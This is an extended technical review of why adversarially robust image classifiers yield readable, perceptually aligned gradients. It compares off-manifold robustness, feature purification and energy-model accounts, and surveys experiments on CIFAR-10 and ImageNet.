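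$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big[ D_i(x) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, D_j(x) \Big].$$

For a picture that is almost certainly a horse, the "zebra" gradient is proportional to the cleaned-up zebra version minus the cleaned-up horse version. The field is the same in both versions, so it cancels and leaves the stripes.

The proof also requires the distractor to be unrelated to the signal, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Suppose the label depends on how dark an animal's coat is, and the lighting varies between photographs. The brightness of the background doesn't predict the label by itself, so it is a distractor under the definition. But an ideal classifier would compare the coat with the background to correct for the lighting, so its gradient would include the background.

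Srinivas and colleagues point out that a useful split may not exist. In ordinary MNIST, the whole digit is signal. With a large and varied set of classes, backgrounds can be correlated with the label, as in a dataset that mixes natural photographs with pictures of deep space. ImageNet's 1,000 classes probably have this problem. If the whole picture is signal, the theorem no longer implies that the gradient will pick out the object. The link to human perception rests on a separate hypothesis that gradients look aligned to people if and only if they lie on the signal manifold.

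### Why an even penalty has uneven effects

Adversarial training applies the same budget in every direction, without any information about the manifold. For a small budget, the worst loss near a photograph is approximately

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\, \lVert \nabla L(x) \rVert_2,$$

so the training roughly amounts to a penalty on the gradient's length. Srinivas and colleagues analyse a closely related penalty, the squared length of the output's gradient. Its on-manifold and off-manifold parts are at right angles, so the objective splits exactly:

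$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \lVert \nabla^{\text{on}} f(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \nabla^{\text{off}} f(x) \rVert^2\Big]$$

The training photographs all lie on the manifold, so fitting their labels depends only on how $f$ varies along it. A classifier with no slope along the manifold could not tell a horse from a zebra, so the label loss $\ell$ limits how far the first penalty can flatten $f$ in those directions. It does not limit the second penalty, so training can reduce off-manifold slopes without losing accuracy.

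A penalty of this kind gives a network most of the robustness that adversarial training provides. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, a network trained with a gradient penalty labelled 51.58% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 56.16% for adversarial training and 0% for standard training.

Real photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so the division is a matter of degree. A linear model makes this easy to calculate. Suppose the input directions are uncorrelated, and in one of them the data have variance $v$ and covariance $c$ with the label. The weight that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda w^2$ is

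$$w = \frac{c}{v + \lambda}.$$

Take a visible direction and a faint one, and a label with variance 1:

| Direction | Variance $v$ | Covariance $c$ | Weight without penalty | Weight with $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Faint | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.099 |

The same penalty divides the weight on the faint direction by 100 and reduces the weight on the visible direction by 1%. Before the penalty, the gradient's faint component is 20 times as large as its visible component, and afterwards it is a fifth as large. The penalty suppresses the faint direction because its variation is small, even though it helps predict the label. It explained 1% of the label's variance, compared with 25% for the visible direction.

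Adding random noise of variance $\lambda$ to each input direction has exactly the same effect on this linear model, so training with noise can flatten faint directions without any attack.

In a direction with no variation, $v$ and $c$ are both zero, and any penalty brings the weight to zero. Srinivas and colleagues use this case in their second argument, that penalizing a linear model's weights confines them to combinations of the training images, so a perturbation at right angles to all the images doesn't change the model's output. Without the penalty, the weights in directions with no variation keep their random starting values, as Melamed and colleagues proved for a two-layer network.

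No one has proved that robust training produces off-manifold robustness in deep networks. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous explanation for it and rely on measurements from CIFAR-10 and a modified version of MNIST. Their argument assumes that the two parts of the gradient can be adjusted independently, but a network's shared weights affect both. Under their argument, training also preserves every slope on the data manifold that is needed to fit the labels, whereas the theorem about ideal classifiers concerns the narrower signal manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* relies on their account to explain why robust gradients follow the manifold. Gradients do follow the manifold when a classifier is much more robust off it than on it, but that isn't the objective of adversarial training.

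The account also implies that a classifier can be made too robust. With a weak penalty, the off-manifold slopes are still larger than the on-manifold ones. A moderate penalty makes them smaller, a regime Srinivas and colleagues call *Bayes-aligned robustness*. An excessive penalty also flattens the on-manifold slopes, which should reduce both accuracy and gradient quality.

### Removing small mixtures from learned features

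Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, trace the noise to small impurities in the features that a network learns. In their model, each picture is a sum of a few features from a dictionary, plus noise. The dictionary has $d$ features, all at right angles to each other, and about $k$ of them are active in any one picture. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the active features, with weight $w^*_j$ for feature $M_j$. They proved that standard training of a two-layer ReLU network gives many hidden units weights of roughly this form, leaving out constants:

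$$w \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d} \sum_{j' \ne j} w^*_{j'} M_{j'}$$

The unit has learned the feature $M_j$ together with a trace of every other feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum of these traces a *dense mixture*.

For $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 27$, which matches a case they analyse, each trace has a size of 0.0027 and the mixture has length 0.27. An ordinary picture of length 1 contains few features, with varying signs, so the mixture typically changes the unit's input by only about 0.0027. A perturbation of length 1 along the mixture changes that input by 0.27, a hundred times as much. Removing the mixture would therefore barely reduce the training loss on ordinary pictures.

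The mixture builds up because gradient descent adds whatever correlates with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all features correlates with it. Overfitting is not the cause, since the proof holds with unlimited training data. Nor is a shortage of dimensions, as in superposition, since the features are at right angles to each other. Adversarial examples contain the mixture at much greater strength, which is why training on them removes it.

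The mixture can dominate the gradient even though it makes up only 7% of a unit's squared weight in the example. The network's gradient is the sum of the weights of its active units. If 27 units are active, one for each active feature, their pure features are at right angles, so their sum has a length of $\sqrt{27}$, or 5.2. Their mixtures, each of length 0.27, all point in nearly the same direction, so their sum has a length of about 27 × 0.27, or 7.3. The mixture then supplies about two thirds of the gradient's squared length. Removing it leaves a gradient made of features already active in the picture, so in this simple network an edit would amplify what the seed contained.

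Allen-Zhu and Li also trained two deep image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10. For most units, the weights before and after adversarial training had a correlation of about 0.8 or more, but their correlation with the random starting weights was 0.2 or less. On ResNet-34, perturbations looked more like actual images after adversarial training. The theory covers only two-layer networks and artificial data, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that mixtures learned from natural images may have more structure than a dense sum.

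### Robust classifiers as energy models

A third account treats the classifier as an implicit model of what pictures look like. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) interprets the logit $S_y(x)$ as the log-probability of picture $x$ and label $y$ occurring together, up to a constant:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{\exp S_y(x)}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *energy* $E(x,y) = -S_y(x)$ is low for probable combinations of picture and label. Summing over the labels gives an energy for the picture alone, $E(x) = -\log \sum_y \exp S_y(x)$, and the usual classification loss equals $E(x,y) - E(x)$. Raising the "zebra" logit therefore makes the picture more probable as a zebra under the model. The result looks like a zebra only if the model's probabilities resemble those of real pictures.

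Standard training does little to produce that resemblance. Training a true energy model involves drawing samples from it, then making real pictures more probable and the samples less probable. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that replacing the samples with real pictures turns this procedure into standard training. A standard classifier can therefore assign high probability to noise, because no training example corrects this error.

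Adversarial examples partly fill that gap. When PGD raises the classification loss, one part of its update lowers $E(x)$, as sampling from an energy model does. The substitute is biased because PGD starts from real photographs, stays within a budget and pushes away from the correct label. Adversarial training also omits one term of the full energy-model update. Wang and colleagues therefore describe it as biased maximum-likelihood training.

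In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) examined the energy around CIFAR-10 photographs. In the example they plotted for a standard classifier, energy was high at the photograph, changed steeply around it and was lower further away, so descending led away from real images. Adversarial training lowers the correct label's energy at the attacked versions of each photograph, which makes the energy around the photograph flatter and lower. They then trained classifiers with random noise instead of attacks. Those trained with strong noise generated recognisable cars, birds and ships, while those trained with a third as much noise generated shapes that were hard to recognise. Their accuracy on clean pictures was almost the same.

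A problem with reading logits as probabilities of pictures is that two classifiers with identical predictions can have completely different logit gradients. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all the class probabilities unchanged but adds $\nabla g(x)$ to every logit's gradient. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because their training loss depends on their gradients.

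Adversarial training does constrain how the class probabilities change around each photograph, which standard training leaves open. But its loss uses the same class probabilities, so $g(x)$ cancels there too. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that the updates during adversarial training raised $E(x)$ about as often as they lowered it. The loss alone can't explain why a robust classifier's logits have readable gradients, so the network's design or the training algorithm must also contribute.

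If modelling the data produces robustness, energy models should be robust without adversarial training. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) found this on CIFAR-10. Its model outperformed the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues under the largest attacks, but classified only 49.6% of clean images correctly.

More recent evidence suggests that modelling the data is not enough alone. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) trained networks of the same design with different balances between modelling pictures and predicting labels. On all six benchmarks of similarity to human vision, the best networks combined the two objectives. One benchmark compared the image regions that mattered to the network with those that people had marked as informative, but none of the six tested whether optimized edits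 were readable.

### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts differ on which part of a photograph should change. According to the theorem about ideal classifiers, the background cancels from the gradient of the log-probability $\log p(y \mid x)$, so raising the log-probability should not alter the background. In an ideal energy model, the background does not cancel from the gradient of a logit, because the logit also measures how probable the whole picture is. Raising the logit should therefore alter the background as well.

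The energy account also predicts that raising a class's logit produces more natural pictures than raising its log-probability. The log-probability includes an extra term, and raising that term makes the picture as a whole less probable. Zhu and colleagues obtained better pictures of ships from a robust classifier when they dropped it. The definition of off-manifold robustness applies to any output of the network, so it gives no reason to prefer the logit.

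Training with random noise distinguishes the accounts more clearly. In the linear example, noise has the same effect as a penalty on the weights, and in the energy account it is a less efficient way to find high-energy pictures near the data. In Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis, however, dense mixtures accumulate even when the training data contains random noise larger than the signal. If these mixtures are the main cause of the unreadable part of the gradient, noise alone should not make gradients readable. But Zhu and colleagues obtained recognisable pictures from noise-trained classifiers, which is evidence against purification as a complete explanation, at least in its two-layer form.

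In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Xiao and colleagues, attacks did more damage in high-variance directions than in low-variance ones. This result fits purification better than an account based on a flat subspace, which predicts more damage in the low-variance directions. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, every feature has about the same variance, and the vulnerable direction combines real features that never occur together, so an attack can succeed without using any direction in which the data barely vary.

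The disagreement that matters most for accentuations is about how a robust network's features relate to a standard network's. If adversarial training only purifies features, a readable edit from the robust network also shows most of what the standard network had learned. If it works as a penalty on slopes, it can also remove faint patterns that helped the standard network classify, and the readable edit will omit them. On the energy account, adversarial training teaches the network about pictures that standard training never covered, so some of the visible features may be new. The high weight correlations support purification, but Allen-Zhu and Li started adversarial training from the standard network's weights, which makes a close match more likely than starting from random weights would.

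## Experiments that keep the optimization and change the training

If training determines the gradient's direction, the same gradient ascent should produce noise on a standard network and readable features on a robust network with the same architecture. Several groups have run this comparison since 2018, though some also changed the ascent slightly.

### Large edits on standard and robust classifiers

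In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues plotted the input gradient of the loss for individual pictures, scaling and clipping the values only for display. The plots looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other visible structure for adversarially trained ones. Slightly earlier, Ross and Doshi-Velez penalized the size of the gradient in networks that classify digits and characters, and found that targeted edits then resembled the target class.

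A gradient can trace the outline of a dog without showing what the dog would turn into, so Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD, raising the loss on the correct label without choosing a target class. For each dataset, they used the same editing budget on every network, much larger than the one used in training. Restricted ImageNet, their largest dataset, groups some ImageNet classes into broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

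| Dataset | Training budget ($\ell_2$) | Editing budget ($\ell_2$) | Editing budget as an average change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 36 grey levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 22 grey levels |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 26 grey levels |

With the standard networks, optimization produced noisy versions of the original pictures, while many of the edits made with the robust networks could pass for pictures of another class. Blending these edits with their originals gave plausible in-between pictures, so the change was still recognizable at partial strength.

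On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training covered changes averaging about 0.7 grey levels, but the edits were 40 times as large. The training objective doesn't require sensible gradients that far from a photograph, so the readable features are an empirical finding. Tsipras and colleagues described their experiments as exploratory and judged the pictures by eye.

Santurkar and colleagues then chose the target class themselves. They used one robust ResNet-50 per dataset and showed randomly selected test images, which makes cherry-picking less likely. Their Restricted ImageNet edits resembled the target classes, but the limit on the size of the change was very loose, at 300. The horse-to-zebra edits are more informative about seeded optimization. They had a limit of 60 and used 80 steps of size 0.5. If each step had that length, the image changed by at most 40 and still acquired stripes.

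### How realistic the pictures are

To avoid relying on their own eyes, Santurkar's group generated 50,000 pictures and scored them automatically. Each picture started from a random draw from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the images of one class, rather than from a photograph, so the seed already had roughly that class's typical colours and layout. The ascent then raised the class score within a perturbation budget of 40.

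The Inception Score uses a standard classifier, Inception, to label the generated pictures:

$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}\Big)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is Inception's probability for label $y$ on picture $x$, and $p(y)$ is its average over all the pictures. The score is high when Inception labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across pictures. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then the leading image-generation network. Real training photographs scored 331.9. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN scored higher, at 9.22 compared with 7.5 for the robust classifier.

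A second measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of Inception's internal activity on generated and real pictures. Lower scores are better. On ImageNet, the robust classifier scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4.

Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other networks. An attack that made Inception certain of every target class would score about 1,000, whatever the pictures looked like. Alternatively, the ascent may exaggerate visible features beyond their natural strength, which would also produce confident labels and unnatural statistics. The two scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, an Inception score of 259.0 is poor evidence of realism.

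The classifier used to make these pictures labelled only 45% of ImageNet images correctly. A network's gradients can therefore produce recognisable features of 1,000 classes even when the network often misclassifies real photographs.

Another of their tests comes closer to an accentuation, because it raised the score of the class the photograph already belonged to. They shrank Restricted ImageNet photographs eightfold, enlarged them again, and optimized them for that class within a budget of 8, about five grey levels per value. The results looked much sharper than ordinary smooth enlargement, especially on the animal. But they were only slightly closer to the original photographs, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 decibels against 21.30 for smooth enlargement, or a mean squared error about 5% lower.

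This measure also penalizes correct detail that is slightly out of place, so it understates the improvement. But sharpness improved a lot and accuracy only a little, which suggests that much of the new detail was typical of the class but absent from the original. Similarly, when the researchers blanked out a patch and let the ascent fill it in, some of the fills looked plausible but differed from what had been there. Convincing fur in an accentuation may likewise be typical of the class rather than present in the seed.

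### Readable edits that change the background

Santurkar and colleagues report a failure that is useful for judging accentuations. They trained a classifier only on horses and zebras, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which caps the change to each value separately. When they raised the "horse" score of a zebra photograph, the result was not a plausible horse. The classifier appeared to associate horses with blue sky.

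The edit failed to turn zebras into horses, but it may have helped explain the classifier by drawing attention to a background cue that a viewer might not have suspected. Confirming that the classifier relies on this cue would require natural images, such as real horses photographed with and without blue sky.

The researchers attribute the failure to how easy the task is, because two classes can differ in background as well as in the animals. With an $\ell_2$ budget, edits made using a classifier trained on the same photographs did add and remove stripes. Two robust classifiers trained on the same pictures can therefore give readable edits of different things, so an edit is evidence about the particular network used to make it.

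Srinivas and colleagues got a result that seems at first to conflict with the blue sky. They added a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit, so that every picture contained a part unrelated to its label. They put noise on either the digit or the letter and measured the change in the network's output. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

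The results are consistent with each other if the sky in the horse photographs helped to predict the label and the letter did not. Robust training can make a network ignore parts of the picture that carry no information about the class, while leaving it dependent on a background that does.

### Raising single units from different seeds

With class scores, it is hard to tell whether a feature came from the seed or the network. Engstrom and colleagues kept the target fixed and varied the seed, starting from randomly chosen photographs and from noise. Each target was a single unit in the last layer before the scores. In a robust ResNet-50, raising a given unit's activation produced the same recognisable concept from every kind of seed. If the concept had come from the seed, it should have changed from one seed to the next.

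They also looked at the unaltered test photographs that most activated the same units, and found the same concepts there. This is better evidence than the edits, because nobody had optimized those photographs. But it covers only each unit's highest activity, and a unit can respond to other things at moderate levels. It also doesn't show how much the unit contributes to any class score.

To add a feature without replacing the picture, Engstrom's group stopped the ascent as soon as the chosen unit was more active than every other unit in the layer. The photographs gained stripes or red limbs but remained recognisable.

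Another of their experiments compares standard and robust networks without relying on anyone's impression of the pictures. Let $R(x)$ be the list of all the activity values in that layer for picture $x$. Starting from picture $x_1$, they searched for the change that would make the layer's activity match its activity on an unrelated picture $x_2$:

$$\min_\delta \lVert R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2$$

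On the standard network, the result usually still looked like $x_1$, though it produced nearly the same activity as $x_2$. On the robust network, the result looked like $x_2$. When the researchers limited the size of $\delta$, the standard network's activity came close to the target within a small distance of $x_1$, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was far above its training budget. Standard networks are easy to manipulate in the layer before the class scores, which people often hope contains meaningful features.

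### Robustness without adversarial training

Adversarial training uses images edited by PGD, and researchers then use PGD again to produce the edits they examine. The readable features might therefore have come from training on PGD edits. Kaur and colleagues tested this with randomized smoothing. They trained a ResNet-50 without any attacks, using only photographs with Gaussian noise added to every pixel value.

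With a standard deviation of 0.5 per value, the noise on a photograph has a norm of about 194, nearly five times the editing budget of 40. The robustness it guarantees is much smaller. If the top two classes have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ after averaging over noisy copies, no change shorter than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can alter the predicted class, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, the guaranteed distance is about 1.2. It is so much shorter than the noise because random changes mostly cancel.

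Edits on the smoothed network resembled the target class, much like those on an adversarially trained one. Combining smoothing with adversarial training made no large difference to the pictures. Adversarial training is therefore not necessary for readable edits.

But smoothing changed the ascent as well as the training. At each step, Kaur and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the picture. For the standard network, they used the gradient at the picture itself and took steps four times as long. Averaging over noisy copies is part of what defines a smoothed classifier, but it is also a form of augmentation, which researchers use elsewhere as an image prior. The averaging wasn't essential, because a single noisy copy per step gave only slightly less developed pictures. But each step still used fresh noise, and running the noisy ascent on a standard network would have shown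 how much that noise contributed.

Srinivas and colleagues provide evidence that avoids this problem. One of their training methods penalizes the length of the gradient without using attacks or noise, and the resulting networks also had perceptually aligned gradients.

### How much robustness gives the best gradients

Srinivas and colleagues trained many ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to find out how alignment changes with robustness. They used gradient penalties, smoothing, adversarial training and a penalty on output changes under noise, each at a range of strengths.

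For each test image, an autoencoder estimated the directions that run along the image manifold. The researchers drew a random change, kept either the part along the manifold or the part perpendicular to it, and measured how far a fixed-size change of each kind moved the network's outputs. To measure alignment, they used LPIPS to compare the network's gradient with one from a *diffusion model*, a generative network that learns to remove noise from images. The diffusion model's denoising step shows how to make an image more probable. LPIPS is a measure of visual similarity that is based on the activity of an AlexNet and tends to agree with human judgements.

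The results fell into three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Alignment with the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher than on-manifold, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than on-manifold | Roughly constant | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

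Their theory of off-manifold robustness predicts this pattern, which appeared with each training method. It also appeared with adversarial training on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. On full-size ImageNet, the ready-made robust networks they tested showed only the rising part.

The alignment measure has some weaknesses. A diffusion model's gradient describes the whole picture, including the background. The background should cancel out of an ideal classifier's gradient, so even a perfect classifier would not match the diffusion model perfectly. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the researchers also summed the gradients of all ten classes and used a diffusion model that ignored class, so they measured resemblance to natural images in general. A version with class-specific gradients gave the same trends, but neither version measured a finished edit.

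Kaur and colleagues examined finished edits at three noise levels. At a standard deviation of 0.25, the ascent scattered features of the target class across the picture, while at 1.0 it tended to draw a single coherent object, even though more smoothing makes a classifier less accurate. They saw no decline in coherence at the highest level, so either all three levels lie below the peak, or coherent edits require more robustness than aligned gradients do.

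The most robust classifier available may not be the best choice for accentuations. Beyond the peak, a network responds less to changes along the manifold, including the differences between real photographs that an accentuation should exaggerate.

### Training for aligned gradients

In the experiments so far, researchers made a classifier more robust and then found readable gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, worked in the other direction. They added a term to the usual classification loss $L_{\text{CE}}$ that pulls each class's gradient towards a chosen target direction $g_c(x)$:

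$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_c \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g_c(x)\big)\Big]$$

Training used only unaltered pictures. The crudest targets used one training image $r_c$ for each class, with $g_c(x) = r_c - x$ pointing from the current picture $x$ towards that image. The best targets came from a diffusion model. As in the theorem about ideal classifiers, subtracting the diffusion model's gradient for images in general from its gradient for class $c$ leaves the direction that makes the class more probable.

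Ganz and colleagues measured robustness with AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks. A picture counts as correctly classified only if the network labels it correctly under all of them. The $\ell_2$ attacks had a budget of 0.5, about 2.3 grey levels per value on CIFAR-10, and the $\ell_\infty$ attacks could change every value by up to 8 grey levels. The adversarially trained networks in the table were trained against $\ell_2$ attacks.

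| Network | Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Under $\ell_2$ attack | Under $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Aligned, one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| ResNet-18 | Aligned, diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Vision transformer | Standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
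| Vision transformer | Aligned, one image per class | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| Vision transformer | Aligned, diffusion model | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

Increasing $\lambda$ made the edits more readable and the network more robust. Under $\ell_2$ attacks of twice the size, the ResNet-18 aligned with the diffusion model kept 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% for the adversarially trained one. The effect was smaller on harder datasets, but on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, alignment still raised accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack from 2.37% to 25.21%.

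Alignment could produce robustness because shrinking the invisible part of the gradient shortens the whole gradient, even though the alignment term doesn't penalize length. In the earlier example, the gradient has a visible part of length 1 and an invisible part of length 10, so its cosine with any purely visible target is at most 0.10. To raise the cosine to 0.9 without changing the visible part, training has to shrink the invisible part to about 0.48. The gradient's length then falls from 10.05 to 1.11, and an attack needs a change about nine times as large for the same gain in score.

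The crude targets support this explanation. The direction towards one arbitrary horse photograph contains little information about what distinguishes horses from other animals, yet such targets gave the ResNet-18 most of the gain in $\ell_2$ robustness that the diffusion model did. For that network, having little noise in the gradient seems to matter more than having the right class features. The transformer gained much less from the crude targets. The diffusion model may also help independently of alignment, by giving the classifier more information about what the training pictures look like.

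The effect isn't limited to convolutional networks such as ResNet. It also appeared in the transformer and in an MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, whose accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack rose from 0.50% to 35.97% with alignment training. But these networks were small and trained from scratch on 32-by-32-pixel pictures, so they are a weak basis for predictions about large transformers. CLIP-type models, which learn to match pictures with captions, could also behave differently because their training has no fixed list of classes.

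### Differences in accuracy, edit size and features

The experiments are good evidence that training affects whether an edit is readable, because the result can change while the network's design and the data stay the same. They also make it unlikely that robustness and aligned gradients are separate properties, one of which causes the other, because training for either tends to produce both. This would happen if both came from removing the large noise component of the gradient. But changing the training also changes other things about a network.

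Robust networks usually make more mistakes on clean pictures, but the results of Ganz and colleagues count against lower accuracy as the explanation for smoother gradients. Their standard transformer labelled 80.51% of clean pictures correctly and had no readable gradients, while the ResNet-18 aligned with the diffusion model had readable gradients at a similar accuracy of 78.56%. Training the transformer with diffusion targets made it more accurate and its edits more readable.

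The size of the edit is harder to control. Tsipras and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues both used the same limit on edit size for standard and robust networks. But at a norm of 40, a standard network's target score has probably risen far beyond anything it reaches on real photographs, so the noise might come from unusual behaviour on unusual inputs. Stopping both networks at the same score would avoid that problem, but the standard network's edit would then be too small to see. The gradient plots from Tsipras and colleagues help because they show the gradient at the original picture, with its contrast raised for display. For the standard networks, the gradient already looked like noise before the picture was changed.

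A third difference is in the features the networks use. Tsipras and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task in which the label is $+1$ or $-1$. One input matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 other inputs is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.04 times the label, so its sign alone predicts the label only 51.6% of the time. The average of these 10,000 inputs predicts the label almost perfectly, but an attacker who can shift every input by 0.08 can make that average predict the wrong label just as reliably.

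A linear classifier with standard training on this task gets more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack. With adversarial training, it gets 95% on both, because it ignores the weak inputs and uses only the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% accuracy under this attack, however it is trained.

An edit made with the robust classifier would change the one strong input, although the standard classifier relies mainly on the other 10,000. Tsipras and colleagues saw a milder version of this in linear classifiers that separate handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. If image networks behave the same way, viewers cannot tell from a robust network's readable edit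 which of the standard network's features are missing.

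## Experiments that keep the standard classifier and change the optimization

To study a standard classifier directly, researchers can leave its weights alone and change how the optimization uses its gradient. Many of these changes amount to multiplying the gradient $g_t$ by a matrix $A$ before each step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta A g_t$$

The classifier determines $g_t$, and the method determines $A$. In plain gradient ascent, $A$ leaves $g_t$ unchanged. Other choices of $A$ keep only certain patterns, or let coarse patterns grow faster than fine ones. To first order, the step changes the score by $\eta\, g_t \cdot A g_t$. This change is never negative if $A$ only stretches or shrinks patterns along perpendicular directions, without reversing any.

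Very different edits can therefore raise the same score. In an extreme case, $A$ could keep only a single bird-shaped pattern. The optimization would then draw a bird, or a bird in negative, for almost any gradient, and the bird would reveal little about the classifier. A matrix that only favours coarse patterns can't force a particular picture in this way. The more specific the patterns a method favours, the less a readable edit reveals about the classifier.

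### Splitting one attack into two parts

Shamir and colleagues split ordinary attacks into a noisy part and a small readable part, and measured how much the readable part contributed. For CIFAR-10, their autoencoder compressed each image to 128 numbers. They changed each number slightly, one at a time, decoded the result and recorded how the picture changed. These 128 changes span a flat approximation of the image manifold near the photograph. The readable, on-manifold part is the attack's projection onto this approximation.

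The effect of each part was measured as the rise in the target logit minus the rise in the original class's logit. On CIFAR-10, the on-manifold part alone produced only 4% of the whole attack's effect. Attacks confined to the manifold had to move the image about six times as far to change its label.

A classifier with a constant gradient would give almost the same numbers. If a fraction $q$ of the gradient's length lies on the manifold, the on-manifold part of a step along the gradient produces a fraction $q^2$ of the gain. An attack confined to the manifold must be $1/q$ times as long as an unconfined one to produce the same gain. The table compares these predictions with the measurements.

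| Dataset | $q$ | Predicted share of effect | Measured share | Predicted relative length | Measured relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.27 | 7% | 8% | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 3% | 4% | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 0.18 | 3% | 2% | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The agreement supports the idea that a standard classifier's gradient contains visible features, but that they contribute little to each step. On ImageNet, the on-manifold edits stayed invisible because they changed the label at an average norm of only 0.85, about half a grey level per value. The corresponding CIFAR-10 attacks averaged about nine grey levels.

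On CIFAR-10, the visible bird and ship features probably came from the classifier rather than the autoencoder. Shamir and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on planes and cars, yet the on-manifold changes made planes look more like birds or ships. The ImageNet examples are weaker evidence because that autoencoder was trained on goldfish and white sharks, so it could have supplied the small orange cluster that the attack added to turn a white shark into a goldfish.

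The size of the on-manifold part is not evidence that it is meaningful. A random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image would have about 20% of its length on a 128-dimensional plane, slightly more than the attack had. Viewers might also see shapes in random noise after the same projection, so a fair test would show them both the projected attack and the projected noise.

### Averaging gradients over many images

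Another way to reduce the noise is to look for a perturbation that works on many photographs. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) argued in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* that a perturbation made for one image mostly reflects that image's peculiarities. They searched for a single perturbation that would move a seed and 256 other ImageNet photographs towards one target class.

At each step, their program computes the gradient for the seed and for 31 of the other photographs. It scales the average of those 31 gradients to have about as much weight as the seed's gradient, combines the two, and adds the result to a running average. It then tries a step in each direction, keeps the one that gives the target class a higher probability, and shrinks the perturbation to a norm of at most 10.

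Averaging gradients over many images helps if the images share the visible part of the gradient more than they share the noise. Suppose each image's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and an image-specific part of length 10. If the specific parts point in unrelated directions, averaging over 256 images shrinks them to about $10/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.6, while the shared part keeps its length. The shared part may still not be readable. Perturbations that fool a network on many images without aiming for a particular class have regular geometric patterns, but Jalwana and colleagues note that these patterns don't look like objects.

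Their own patterns, obtained on a standard VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, show recognisable features of classes such as "nail" and "centipede". ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2, all with standard training, gave comparable results. None of the 256 photographs were from the target class, so the features can't have come from pictures of it.

The researchers overstate their result when they claim that the patterns emerge without any priors. After the first search, a refinement step feeds the perturbation through the classifier's convolutional layers, finds the regions with high average activity, multiplies the perturbation by five there and deletes the rest. The activity comes from the model under study, but keeping only the strongest regions favours compact shapes. The researchers also chose the stopping point, an average target probability of 0.8, according to how clear the patterns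 looked.

Another of their experiments shows that the procedure affects where a feature appears. They pasted a uniform 64-by-64-pixel patch in the same place in every photograph, and the centipede patterns formed on or near it. Gradients are more likely to match where the images are identical, so the position of a pattern isn't evidence that the model detected something there in the seed.

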